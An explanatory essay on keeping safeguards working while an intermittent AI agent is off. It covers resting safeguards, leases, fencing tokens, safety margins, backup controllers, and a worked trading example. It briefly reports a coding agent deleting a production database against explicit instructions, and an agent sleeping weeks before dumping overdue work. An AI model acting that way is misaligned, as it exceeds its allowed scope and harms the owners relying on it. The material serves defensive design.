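# Safeguards that must keep working while an intermittent AI agent is not running

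## What an intermittent agent leaves behind between sessions

An AI agent is a computer system in which a generative model, usually a large language model, chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The software sends the model a text describing the task and the situation, performs the action the model proposes, and sends back the result so that the model can propose the next one. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, describes this software as scaffolding that equips the model with tools. With these tools an agent can send email, run code, rent computers or trade. NIST limited its questions to agents that can cause "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself". Such changes raise a particular difficulty when an agent runs for only part of the day, because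 they stay in force after it stops.

### Why agents run in bursts

Cost is a large part of the explanation. Every call to a model costs money, including calls that lead to no action. *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a desktop assistant that by default checks every 15 seconds whether its user needs help. The model has to process the user's recent activity 240 times an hour, even if the assistant stays silent each time.

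*SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) measured the cost of constant monitoring on tasks that consist mostly of waiting, such as watching a jobs page until a suitable vacancy appears. Some agents had a plain sleep tool, which let them pause for a fixed time before checking the page again. Others had a tool that detects changes in the page and returns control to the agent when a stated condition seems to hold. With GPT-5.4 as the model and tasks stretched to 40 minutes, the agents with the sleep tool cost $4.65 and completed 56% of the tasks, while those with the change detector cost $0.48 and completed 69%. In the second group, something simpler than a language model monitored the page while the agent waited.

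Much work is also periodic. A daily summary, for example, needs one run a day. ChatGPT's scheduled tasks start at set times or on events such as an incoming email. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* advises users to run tasks less often, because even a run with nothing to report can use up a subscriber's allowance. Event triggers suit businesses too. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a supply-chain agent that starts when stock falls below a threshold, works through the reordering procedure and writes a purchase order into the company's planning system, without anyone opening a conversation.

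The mechanism that restarts the agent matters. *ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran agents through simulated weeks of replayed news and market data and compared three arrangements: the model chooses how long to sleep, the model writes a small "watcher" program that wakes it when needed, or a scheduler starts it at set times. In one run with the sleep tool, an agent that was supposed to send its user a daily digest worked normally for a week, slept for three weeks, and tried to deliver everything outstanding on the last day. A scheduler outside the model guards against that failure, although the agents in this experiment could edit their own schedules. Many products have such a component. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes a general architecture in which a runtime surrounding the model checks for new events, queued tasks and scheduled jobs.

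An *intermittent agent* is an AI agent that runs in separate sessions, on a schedule or when triggered, and does nothing in between. A *session* is one continuous period in which the agent runs. The *gap* is the time between the end of one session and the start of the next. The agent design *Synergy* (2026) separates sessions in the same way, opening a new one with its own trace and outputs when each item on the agent's agenda comes due. A scheduler may keep running throughout the gap, but it can only start things and cannot detect that the plan has become a bad one.

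The field's vocabulary is unsettled. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent "always-on" even if it runs only once a day, provided its behaviour depends on state carried over from earlier runs. Most intermittent agents are always-on in this sense.

### Standing commitments

A *standing commitment* is anything the agent set up that can still have effects after its session ends. Memory alone does not qualify. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of persistence, including episodic memory, which stores observations from earlier encounters, and authority persistence, which keeps credentials or permission to act after the original interaction. It treats durable permissions as a different kind of risk from durable memory. The risks differ because a mistaken note in a memory file does no harm until the agent runs again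 and reads it, whereas an open order can be filled while the agent is not running.

A record left behind by an agent matters between sessions if another system will act on it while the agent is off. How long the record lasts is a poor guide to this. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* classifies credentials and permissions as persistent state and the queue of pending tasks as ephemeral, which is a reasonable way to organise an agent's storage, but a queue entry that exists for only ten minutes can still trigger a payment before it expires. It therefore helps to sort standing commitments by what they do while the agent is off.

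Some commitments, such as an open order at an exchange, a timer, or a webhook (a web address that one service calls when something happens in another), wait for a trigger. They may show no activity for days, then take effect immediately on terms the agent set in an earlier session, perhaps for reasons that no longer apply.

Some things an agent leaves behind keep running without any further trigger, such as a background process that writes to a disk or a rented machine that adds to a bill. If one is forgotten, the harm usually grows with the length of the gap between sessions, whereas a forgotten order that waits for a trigger may do harm or not depending on whether the trigger ever comes.

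A third group consists of permissions to act. An access token is a string of characters that a service accepts as proof of permission. A stored approval similarly lets a later action go through without asking a person again. Neither does anything by itself, but whoever holds one can use it, whether that is the agent in its next session, another program with a copy, or a thief. Ding and colleagues point out that a cached credential can keep granting access long after the user meant it to expire.

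An agent can also leave behind commitments that bind others, or bind its owner to others, such as a hotel booking, a delivery date or a refund promised to a customer. These are the hardest to take back because part of the commitment now lies with someone else. Ding and colleagues place such effects outside the agent's internal state because the agent does not fully own them once it has made them. The law can also hold people to them. Under an Ohio statute on automated transactions, as published by Trellis, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract even if no individual was aware of what the agents did or reviewed the resulting terms. The Model Law on Automated Contracting from UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, likewise covers systems that form or perform contracts without a person's review. Whether a particular promise is enforceable depends on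 the contract law that applies to it, but the fact that the agent was off at the time is unlikely to settle the question.

The groups overlap. A rented machine keeps running and may also store a token, and a queued job may wait until midnight and then make a booking. Sorting them is still useful because the remedies differ. An order has to be cancelled before its trigger arrives, and a process has to be stopped. A token has to expire or the service has to revoke it, and cancelling a booking may need the other party's consent. Shutting down the program that created these things does none of this by itself. Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, a formal account of leftover authority, that the exit of a process establishes only that one process has ended.

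### What must hold, what must lapse, what to check

The designers of an intermittent agent have to decide what must stay in effect until the next session, what must expire before then, and what the agent must check when it resumes.

Anything that must hold while the agent is not running needs a *resting safeguard*, a protection that works without the agent. Examples are a spending cap at a cloud provider and an order that sells an asset if its price falls too far. A resting safeguard can be simple. In one of Jin and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to check market prices and send notifications. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small and inexpensive model, did this with perfect accuracy when it could write a watcher program to do both. It performed poorly under the other two arrangements, where it had to wake and do the task itself. The weakness of a resting safeguard is that it does only what the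 agent set it to do. Most resting safeguards are also standing commitments, usually ones that wait for a trigger, and like other standing commitments they can outlast their purpose.

A right that must lapse should be granted as a *lease*, which ends at a set time unless someone renews it. A lease ends without anyone acting, whereas revocation requires someone to act, and the agent, which knows most about the right, cannot do so during the gap between sessions. The drawback is that a lease needed throughout the gap must last at least that long. One way around this is a *standing delegation*, a long-lasting grant that cannot itself be used to act and only allows another service to issue short-lived permissions for each session.

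A *dead-man mechanism* covers the case in which the agent fails to return. It is a device outside the agent that acts when an expected signal from the agent does not arrive, for instance by cancelling all open orders. This signal is often a *heartbeat*, which a program sends regularly to show that it is still running. Some agent products also use "heartbeat" for a scheduled wake-up, which is a signal to the agent rather than from it. Dead-man mechanisms are hard to apply to intermittent agents because these agents are normally silent between sessions.

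Designers have to choose what happens when a safeguard breaks. A mechanism that *fails closed* blocks further action, while one that *fails open* lets action continue. Security engineers often prefer failing closed, which is sound for a token that can spend money. It is less obviously right when the blocked action would be protective. If a fault causes an exchange to reject every order from an account, it blocks emergency sales as well as reckless purchases.

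The check on return exists because the agent's records may be *stale*, meaning true or valid when recorded but no longer so. For example, orders may have filled, prices may have moved, or a customer may have changed their mind. For agents that run continuously or on a schedule, Ding and colleagues stress whether it is appropriate to act on stored state at all. For agents that start on demand, they stress whether state from an earlier session still authorises the action the agent is about to take. An agent returning after a long gap arguably faces both problems. It also has to learn which of its commitments have passed their *commit point*, the last moment at which an action can still be withheld. After that point, the agent can no longer cancel the action and can only try to repair the outcome.

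Research has so far paid more attention to carrying state over than to discarding it. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded, 269 deal with retrieving state, 66 with forgetting it and 27 with rolling it back. They describe the collection as a scoped map and not a census, so the exact proportions are only a rough guide, but the imbalance is large.

### Why an instruction in the prompt is not a safeguard

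A protection written only into the agent's instructions, such as a limit on losses or a rule to cancel anything that looks wrong, has no effect between sessions. A prompt influences events only when software sends it to a model and the model produces an output. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the standard programming interface to the company's Claude models is stateless, so the developer's software has to send the full conversation with every request. A newer option, still in beta, keeps the conversation on the server for a while, which saves the developer from resending text but does not run the model between requests. Once a session's last request is over, the instruction is only stored text, and even a perfectly obedient model can't act on it until software calls the model again.

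This problem is separate from the more familiar one that models sometimes disobey. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls rules that exist only as requests to a model "Pretty Please" enforcement, and cites a coding agent that deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar argument more formally: a prompt changes how likely an agent is to propose a forbidden action, but cannot stop the action once the agent proposes it. It favours a policy engine that every proposed action must pass through before it can execute.

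That remedy works while the agent is running, but between sessions the agent proposes no actions for the engine to inspect. An order the engine approved last night can fill this morning. Protection between sessions therefore has to operate where the effect will occur, at the exchange, the cloud provider or the service that accepts the token. The prompt can still include instructions to leave a stop order in place before a session ends and to check open orders when the next one begins.

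### A trading agent with two open orders

For example, an agent might trade a single asset in a market open 24 hours a day, running for ten minutes every 12 hours. At the end of a session it holds 1,000 units, bought at $50 each, and leaves behind two open orders and a token.

The first order is a stop order to sell those 1,000 units if the price falls to $46. It stays inactive until the price reaches that level, then becomes a market order, an instruction to sell at once at whatever price is available. According to the SEC's *Types of Orders*, a guide for investors from the US securities regulator, a market order guarantees that the trade will happen but not its price. The agent could instead have used a "stop-limit" order, which sets a minimum price. According to FINRA's *Understanding Order Types Can Save Time and Money*, from the body that oversees US brokers, that kind of order guarantees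 the price, but the sale might not happen.

Its second order is a limit order to buy 500 more units, which can execute only at $48 or lower. The token is a credential that lets whoever holds it place further orders on the account.

Both orders wait for a trigger, and the token gives its holder authority. Only the sell order is a resting safeguard; the buy order reflects the agent's view of the market when its session ended. The agent's notes for the next session record 1,000 units and two open orders. Until that session starts, no part of the agent is following the price, and the exchange's systems will execute any order whose trigger price is reached.

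## Theory: how much safety margin must last until the next session

Control engineers have long worked with computers that act only at intervals. The computer reads its sensors, calculates a command and sends it, and the machine follows that command until the next one arrives. This is *sampled-data control*, and keeping the last command in force between updates is a *zero-order hold*. The intervals are often fractions of a second, whereas the trading agent's gap lasts 12 hours, but in both cases whatever the controller leaves in force has to keep the system safe until the controller can act again.

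*Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026), a survey of language models in control systems, applies this idea to models that adjust a system's goals and limits from time to time. The settings stay constant between calls to the model and remain in place if a call fails. An intermittent agent's standing commitments behave in much the same way, so a missed session leaves them in force for longer. However, the systems that Du and Chan recommend have a fast, certified controller working between calls, while the trading agent has only the exchange's rules for executing orders.

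### The margin condition

Let h be the distance between the current state and a limit it must not cross, L the highest speed at which the state can move toward that limit, and T the time until the controller can act again. After a time t, the state has moved at most L·t toward the limit, so a distance of at least h − L·t remains. This is smallest at the end of the gap, when t = T. The state therefore stays within the limit throughout the gap if

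h ≥ L·T.

Within a given time, the state can move no farther than its maximum speed multiplied by that time. The derivation depends on this bound, which *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (Breeden, Garg and Panagou, 2021) states for a general class of systems. A designer who knows only the maximum speed needs a margin at least this large, because the state might move straight toward the limit at full speed.

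In the trading example, the price is $50 when the session ends and the stop order is at $46, so h is $4. Suppose the price can fall by at most $0.25 an hour. A 12-hour gap then uses at most $3 of the margin and leaves at least $1. The longest safe gap is 16 hours. If one session fails to start, the gap becomes 24 hours and the price could fall by $6, which is more than the margin.

Being just inside the limit when the agent returns may not be enough either. *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart* (Jagtap, Abdi and colleagues, 2018) studies a controller that stops running while its computer restarts, during which the motors follow the last command. Each command must keep the machine within its limits through the next control cycle and any restart that follows. It must also leave the machine in a state from which the controller can continue safely, whether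 or not a restart happens. Adding a reserve r for recovery to the simple condition above gives h ≥ L·T + r. A longer restart leaves fewer states from which the controller can meet these requirements, and for some systems there are none.

The safety margin should also allow for measurement error. The guarantee in *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (Oruganti, Naghizadeh and Ahmed, 2023) assumes bounds on both outside disturbances and measurement errors. If an agent's reading of its margin could be wrong by $0.50, the agent should plan as though it had $0.50 less than the reading.

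Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, uses a similar calculation to estimate how long a group of AI models can work without human intervention. The margin is the amount by which achievable quality exceeds required quality, after a deduction for the complexity of the work. In a reconstructed software project, the margin was 0.064 and quality drifted downward by 0.012 per unit of time, which gives an estimate of about 5.3 units. In synthetic simulations, the time varied with the drift rate as predicted, but the formula overestimated it by about 20%. The estimate is also an average, and with random variation around a steady drift, more than half of the runs would fall below the required quality before that time, so a cautious designer would schedule the next check considerably earlier.

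### Barrier functions between checks

So far L has been a fact about the outside world. An agent can sometimes control it, for example by choosing how many machines to rent and therefore how fast it spends. Control engineers handle such cases with *control barrier functions*. A barrier function measures the distance h to a limit, and an accompanying rule restricts how fast h may shrink. In a simple version the rule is

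dh/dt ≥ −k·h,

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and k is a positive constant. The closer the state is to the limit, the more slowly it may approach, so it never crosses.

*Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) points out that this guarantee depends on the controller updating its commands continuously. Suppose an agent has $400 left in its cloud budget and k is 10% an hour, so the rule lets it spend $40 an hour at first. A controller that is always running would lower this limit as the budget shrinks. But if the agent rents machines for $40 an hour and then stops running for 12 hours, the money will run out after ten, even though the agent obeyed the rule when it checked. For the budget to last all 12 hours, the machines can cost at most $33.33 an hour.

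Breeden and colleagues add a correction for what can happen between checks. In one version, the correction is the time between checks multiplied by the maximum speed and a constant that reflects how quickly the terms of the rule change as the state moves. The controller must then stay farther from the limit, by a distance proportional to the time between checks. Another version uses the current direction of movement and allows only for how sharply it could change. This distance grows with the square of the time between checks, so it is small when checks are frequent but quadruples when that time doubles. In a simulation of a small vehicle avoiding an obstacle, with a time step of 0.1, the first version required a distance of at least 0.54 units and the second only 0.013.

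*Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control* (2025) also estimates movement between checks from how the state is changing. *Adversarial Robustness for Matrix Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2026) extends the theory to groups that may include hostile agents.

Large margins can rule out useful actions. Breeden and colleagues tested the vehicle in a corridor 0.3 units wide between two obstacles, and only the controllers with the smallest margins got through. The others stopped because their margins around the two obstacles left too little space. Similarly, an agent with many cautious limits could have no useful action that satisfies all of them.

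### Choosing the next wake-up from the margin

With a fixed schedule, the agent has to adjust its commitments to fit the gap. In *self-triggered control*, the controller instead calculates at each turn how long its latest command will remain safe and schedules its next turn accordingly. In the simple case, rearranging the margin condition gives T = h/L. With a $4 margin, the trading agent could stay off for 16 hours. If the price were $47 at its next session, the margin would be only $1, and the agent would need to return within four hours or reduce the risk before stopping.

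In *Self-triggered Control for Safety Critical Systems using Control Barrier Functions*, Yang, Belta and Tron (2019) call this interval the safe period. If there are several limits, the controller calculates a safe period for each and uses the shortest. Yang and colleagues simulated an object that had to reach a target without leaving a permitted range. A controller that updated every 0.75 seconds let the object cross the boundary, while the self-triggered controller updated more often near the boundary and kept the object inside. The method depends on an accurate model of how the system moves. If the controller must learn the model from data, as in *Control Barriers in Bayesian Learning of System Dynamics* (2020), the safe period holds only with a stated probability.

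Self-triggering needs only a timer between sessions. Waking the controller when something happens requires another program to monitor for events. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) uses this approach for agents that operate a computer through its screen. A small monitoring model wakes the agent when the screen seems ready, and if it doesn't, the agent wakes after a maximum waiting time. An intermittent agent could use the same combination, with the safe period as its maximum wait.

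The agent should not control the timer that starts its next session. *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (Abdi, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes such a timer for machines whose software an attacker might take over. After each restart, the computer disconnects from outside networks and calculates how long the machine would stay safe if an attacker fully controlled it. It then sets a separate hardware timer to force the next restart within that time. The timer accepts only one setting per restart, so an attacker cannot postpone it. If the machine is already too close to a safety limit, a simple safety controller runs until the margin is large enough. With a similar timer, an AI agent could request an earlier session but could not delay the latest safe one. This would have helped with the news-digest agent described earlier, which slept for three weeks.

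### When the price jumps

Abdi and colleagues rely on inertia, since a room takes time to heat up even if an attacker turns the heating to maximum. Prices have no such inertia. A figure such as $0.25 an hour describes how fast a market usually moves and is not an upper limit.

Suppose the price falls gradually from $50. The agent's buy order for 500 units fills at $48, so the agent owns 1,500. The price reaches $47, and the next trade is at $41. That is below $46, so the stop order sells 1,000 units at $41, for a loss of $9 each, or $9,000. The 500 new units have no stop order. They cost $48 each and are now worth $41, which adds a loss of $3,500. The total loss is $12,500, although the stop at $46 seemed to limit it to about $4,000.

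| What the price does | Loss with the stop order only | Loss with both orders |
|---|---:|---:|
| Falls gradually to $46, where the stop order sells | $4,000 | $5,000 |
| Falls to $47, then jumps to $41, where the stop order sells | $9,000 | $12,500 |

The margin condition fails for the jump because no value of L based on gradual movement describes a $6 move between two trades. The exchange could never have sold at $46. A shorter gap between sessions makes a jump less likely while the agent is off, but even a running agent could not have sold at a price no buyer offered.

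Theory for systems with jumps usually gives a probability of safety rather than a firm guarantee. *Synthesis of Partially Observed Jump-Diffusion Systems via Control Barrier Functions* (2021) derives an upper bound of γ + cT on the chance of reaching an unsafe state within time T, where γ and c are constants. If γ were 1% and c were 0.2% per hour, the bound would be 3.4% for a 12-hour gap and 5.8% for a 24-hour gap. The bound does not limit how severe a failure would be.

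The buy order creates a separate problem, even if the price never jumps. Suppose the owner will accept a loss of up to $4,000 and the price falls steadily by $0.25 an hour. The loss on the original 1,000 units alone would reach $4,000 after 16 hours. But once the price falls below $48, the buy order raises the holding to 1,500 units, and the total loss reaches $4,000 after 13 hours and 20 minutes. A 15-hour gap would therefore be safe for the original holding alone or the buy order alone, but not for both together. Calculating a safe period for each commitment separately and taking the shortest does not solve this.

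The calculation has to cover everything that could take effect during the gap. Enlarging the stop order to 1,500 units would cover the new purchase, but if the buy order had not filled, the stop order would include 500 units the agent did not own. In this case the simplest remedy is to cancel the buy order before the session ends, although the agent would then miss the cheaper purchase if the price dips and recovers.

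### Triggering an attempt or limiting the loss

A stop order guarantees an attempt to sell but not the price, and stops have failed badly in real markets for this reason. *SEC Investor Education Office Offers Advice on "Stop" and "Stop-Limit" Orders*, Lofchie's summary of the regulator's advice, notes that a brief price move during the day can trigger a stop order, which may then sell when the owner would rather it did not. But a stop order costs little to leave in place and lets the agent keep its whole position while prices are calm.

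A stop-limit order with a minimum price of $45 would not have sold anything at $41. The agent would still own the 1,000 units, with a paper loss of $9,000 that could shrink or grow.

Other safeguards, such as holding less, limit the loss without relying on a sale at the right moment. If the worst plausible price is $41, a holding of 444 units bought at $50 keeps the loss below $4,000, but the agent also gives up more than half of any gain. This limit still depends on the estimate of the worst plausible price. To keep the loss within $4,000 even if the asset became worthless, the agent could hold at most 80 units.

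A hard cap makes a service refuse anything beyond a set amount. A cap of 1,000 units on the account would have blocked the buy order and avoided the $3,500 loss, but it would not have affected the $9,000. It would also block purchases the owner would have welcomed. For rented machines, a prepaid balance can cap spending if the supplier stops the service when the money runs out. The owner must tie up the money in advance and accept that useful work may stop too.

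The owner could also pay someone else to take the risk. A put option gives its holder the right to sell at an agreed price until a set date. An option on 1,000 units at $46 would limit the loss on those units to $4,000 plus the price of the option, however far the market fell. At $0.50 a unit, the option would cost $500 each time the agent renewed it, even if the market never fell. It would not cover the extra 500 units, and it would protect the owner only to the extent that the seller could pay.

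A trigger is reasonable when prices move gradually and there are always buyers. When a price jump could cause a loss the owner cannot afford, the agent needs a safeguard that already limits the possible loss before the gap begins.

### Backup controllers

Some situations need a response that the agent cannot set in advance, such as selling a large holding in stages. A backup controller can respond while the main one is absent. The standard design is the *Simplex architecture*, which *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes as a capable but unverified controller paired with a simple backup that engineers can verify. The system switches to the backup as it approaches an unsafe region.

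Where the backup runs matters for an intermittent agent. In the design by Jagtap and colleagues, both controllers share a computer, so neither is available during a restart and the last command has to be safe by itself. Other versions put the backup on separate hardware, where it keeps working when the main computer is off. An intermittent agent can likewise either leave commitments that remain safe for the whole gap or leave a small program running elsewhere to manage its commitments. Stop orders and programs that cancel open orders when an agent goes silent are very limited examples of the second option.

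A backup needs enough time to work. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) defines a *backup set* as the states in which the backup can keep the system safe indefinitely. The main controller may operate only in states from which the backup could safely reach this set within a fixed time. For the trading agent, the backup set might be an all-cash account. If the backup needs an hour to sell everything without pushing the price down too far, it has to start while the margin still covers any losses during that hour.

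*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes such a filter on an experimental F-16 fighter jet. The main controller, which could be a person or an AI system, has control when the aircraft is well inside the safe region. The filter gives the backup more influence as the aircraft approaches the boundary, where the backup has full control.

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) applied the same approach to language-model agents. One simulated agent had to keep a shopping cart below a $50 budget, with the margin defined as the budget minus the total price. It could remove at most five items before checkout, so a cart could already be too far over budget to fix before any money was spent. Pandya and colleagues trained a small language model to predict such failures and choose corrective actions. The small model kept seven of eight carts within budget, the same number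 as the much larger GPT-4o without special training.

Their driving simulation gave clearer evidence. When each system had to choose the actions itself, the trained model reached the goal safely in 77% of runs, compared with 40% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. In a separate test, a guardrail that could only stop the agent had the lowest failure rate because stopping ended the simulation, but it completed no more journeys than the unprotected agents. An account with open orders may need someone to manage them, just as a moving car needs someone to steer it. However, the trained model overestimated its ability to recover, identifying only 56% of the actions after which its recovery attempt failed.

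Simplex is meant to let engineers replace the main controller without repeating the safety analysis, which would help with AI agents whose models change often. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) argues that no one had precisely stated the conditions for this and that a common way of certifying such systems violates them. Du and Chan call the general lack of formal stability proofs the main open problem for language models in control loops. Their own account of how errors and longer intervals affect stability is a design template rather than a proven result.

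People can also serve as the backup, but their skills may fade if the agent rarely needs help. For energy systems with highly autonomous agents, *A-CPES* (2026) proposes regular "unplug-the-agent" drills, in which operators withdraw the agent and test whether staff can take over in time. The equivalent for an intermittent agent would be to skip a scheduled session in a test environment and check whether the agent's commitments stay within their limits until the following session.

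## Theory: permissions that expire

A safety margin protects against price changes and other outside events while the agent is not running, but not against someone using a permission the agent left behind. Such permissions should therefore expire. Research on AI agents has given the subject little attention. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded, only 72 deal with authority, and almost none offer a way to withdraw a permission during operation or let it expire. Much of the relevant theory comes from work on an older problem, keeping copies of files up to date across a network.

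### What a lease promises

In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) proposed leases for a system in which workstations keep copies of files stored on a server. A workstation with a lease on a file can read its own copy without asking the server whether the file has changed. During the lease, the server must not let anyone change the file without the workstation's approval. When the lease ends, the workstation must stop relying on its copy unless it renews the lease and fetches any newer version.

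Suppose a workstation has a ten-second lease on a program file and an administrator tries to install a new version. The server requests approval from every leaseholder. If a workstation can't reply because it has crashed or lost its connection, the server waits for its lease to expire and then installs the file. This is safe even if no message gets through, because the lease's end was fixed when it began. Lost messages and crashes can delay the installation, but no workstation uses an out-of-date file. If the server itself crashes but has a record of the longest lease it ever granted, it can block all changes for that long after restarting. To a service, an intermittent agent between sessions looks just like a crashed workstation, and a lease handles both the same way.

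The scheme does depend on clocks. If the server's clock runs fast, the server treats a lease as over and changes the file while the holder still relies on its copy. A slow clock at the holder has the same effect. The opposite errors only cause extra messages. The two clocks need not show the same time, as long as they run at nearly the same speed and the server states the lease as a duration. The holder then subtracts an allowance:

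usable time = lease term − time for delivery and processing − allowance for clock error.

If a ten-minute lease takes two seconds to arrive and the clocks could disagree by three seconds, the holder should stop relying on it after nine minutes and 55 seconds. With access tokens, the main risk is a slow clock at the service, which checks the expiry time at each request and would keep accepting an expired token. A slow clock at the agent leads only to refused requests.

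Shorter leases reduce the wait after a failure but must be renewed more often. Gray and Cheriton estimated the trade-off from a recording of file use on their own system. When workstations shared no files, a ten-second lease cut the traffic needed to keep copies consistent to 10% of what it would be if workstations checked every time. Total server traffic was then only 4.5% higher than with leases that never end, so longer leases could reduce it only slightly more.

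A ten-second lease worked well because the workstation read files almost once a second. The trading agent uses its permissions for ten minutes and then not at all for nearly 12 hours, so no single length suits both periods. Automatic renewal doesn't help, because a background program that refreshed the agent's token throughout the gap would turn a short lease into a permanent one. Gray and Cheriton note that an idle workstation that keeps renewing its leases also adds to the server's load and holds rights it isn't using.

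An access token also guarantees less than a file lease. While a file lease lasts, the file can't change without the holder's approval, but a trading token can stay valid after the price, the account or the owner's wishes have changed.

### A program that wakes up after its lease has ended

The holder of a lease is a poor choice to enforce its expiry. Kleppmann (2016) explains why with the example of a lock, a lease that lets only one program at a time change a file. Program 1 obtains the lock and then freezes, perhaps because its language runtime has paused it to free memory. The lock expires, and program 2 obtains it and changes the file. Program 1 then resumes as if it still held the lock and overwrites program 2's work. The database HBase used to have this bug.

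Checking the time just before writing does not solve the problem, because the pause can fall between the check and the write. The network can also delay the request after the program has sent it. In one incident at GitHub, packets took about 90 seconds to arrive.

Kleppmann's remedy is a *fencing token*, a number that increases each time the lock service grants the lock. Program 1 receives 33 and program 2 receives 34, and each sends its number with every write. The storage service records the highest number it has processed. When program 1 later sends a write with 33, the service rejects it because it has already processed 34. Hazelcast, a distributed computing platform, builds such numbers into its locks. According to its documentation, the outside service that receives the write must likewise reject old numbers.

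The example comes from a criticism of Redlock, a Redis locking algorithm that does not produce increasing numbers. Redlock's creator published a rebuttal, and Kleppmann acknowledged some good points in it but stood by his conclusion. The disagreement matters less when a lock only prevents duplicated effort. If two sessions of a news-digest agent overlap, the user may receive the same email twice, whereas two overlapping trading sessions could buy the same asset twice.

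For an intermittent agent, session numbers can serve as fencing tokens. Suppose session 41 hangs while waiting for a reply from the model, and 12 hours later the scheduler starts session 42, which cancels the buy order. Session 41 then receives its reply and tries to place a new order based on the old plan. If the exchange records the highest session number it has received, it rejects the order. Otherwise, the owner can route all orders through a small program that does the same check.

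Fencing works only after the newer session has contacted the service. If session 41 resumes before session 42 has contacted the exchange, or if session 42 never starts, the exchange has no higher number on record and accepts the old order. The service therefore also needs to check the expiry time.

### Limits by time and by number of uses

Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, calculates how many actions an agent could still take after its owner withdraws a permission. The paper treats an access token as a copy of a permission, which can go out of date much as a workstation's copy of a file can. If the agent performs v actions per unit of time and the token has a lifetime of TTL (short for "time to live"), the number of unauthorised actions is at most

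v · TTL.

A token can instead cover a fixed number of uses, n, after which the agent must ask the issuer for a new one. If the owner withdraws permission after k uses, the agent can make at most n − k more before it needs a renewal, which the issuer refuses. The number of unauthorised actions is therefore at most n, however fast the agent acts.

In Parakhin's simulation, an agent performed 100 operations per time step and lost its authorisation at the start. It carried out 6,000 unauthorised operations with a 60-step lease, 500 when the issuer sent a revocation message that took five steps to arrive, and 50 with a limit of 50 uses. The agent always ran at the same speed, so these results are the formulas with numbers filled in.

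A use limit is not always better. In another scenario, ten payment agents acted at random, in about half of the time steps. On average, they carried out 32.3 unauthorised operations under a 60-use limit and 29.9 under a 120-step lease, which had only 20 steps left when the owner withdrew the permission. A use limit helps when the agent could otherwise act many more times than the limit allows before the lease ends.

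Smaller limits also require more frequent renewals, at 2% of operations with a limit of 50 and 10% with a limit of ten. Parakhin acknowledges that the bound limits the number of actions, not the harm they do, so an attacker could choose the n most damaging ones. Withdrawing a permission does not erase what the agent has already read. The simulations involved at most ten agents.

Suppose that someone steals the trading agent's token as soon as the service issues it and can place 60 orders a minute:

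| Token | Most orders the thief can place | When it stops working |
|---|---:|---|
| Ten minutes | 600 | At the end of the session |
| One hour | 3,600 | 50 minutes into the gap |
| 12 hours | 43,200 | When the next session starts |
| 30 days | About 2.6 million | After about 60 sessions |
| 20 uses, no time limit | 20 | After the twentieth order |

These figures assume that the thief can't renew the token. If the stolen token is enough to obtain a new one, the thief can get around a 20-use limit by renewing after every 20 orders. The owner may not notice the theft during the gap, and so may not withdraw permission. The rate of 60 orders a minute should also be the fastest the exchange will accept, since a thief has no reason to keep to the agent's usual pace.

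A thief could keep a 20-use token with no time limit for months and use it when the market is most vulnerable. Adding a time limit prevents this and caps the number of actions at the smaller of v·TTL and n. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) gives the example of a permission to send money that lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. Neither limit restricts the size of an order, so a separate cap on amounts is needed to stop a single order from spending the whole balance.

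Limits on separate tokens can also add up to more than the owner intended. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of two purchasing agents that may each buy one item, although the task allows only one in total. The same can happen with successive sessions of one agent. If every session gets a fresh 20-use token, the trading agent can place 40 orders a day and 1,200 in 30 days. A monthly limit needs a counter that carries over between sessions and is stored where the agent can't reset it.

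Agents often pass permissions to other programs, which could outlast the session. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires a permission that one agent passes to another to expire no later than the original. An attacker who takes over an agent then gains only the permissions that have not yet expired. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao apply the same rule to use limits, so a delegated token can't allow more calls than its parent. Two delegated tokens could still together exceed the parent's limit, and preventing that again takes a shared counter.

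### Ending access when the work ends

Setting a time limit requires guessing how long the work will take. Another approach is to withdraw access when the work is done. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) introduces PORTICO, a monitor that sits between a coding agent's model and its tools and withdraws the access granted for each part of a task when that part is done.

In one example, the agent must add a timeout setting to one file and carry the change through to a second. It starts with access to the first file and its tests. When it requests the second, the monitor checks the request against a written contract for the task and issues a handle, a reference that works only for that file and that grant. When the tests pass, the monitor cancels the handle. The file's name may still be in the model's context, but the agent can no longer open it. The monitor acts only on trusted events,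 such as the result of tests it started itself or a signal from the software that manages the workflow, and not on the model's statement that it has finished.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same access at the same moments but never withdrew it. Each version completed all ten of its runs within the contract. When the agent tried to read a file again after the subtask had closed, PORTICO refused all ten attempts and the other version allowed all ten. This difference was expected, since the other version had no rule for refusing. Their equal performance before that point is more informative, because it means that an owner who looked only at the finished work would not have noticed the leftover access.

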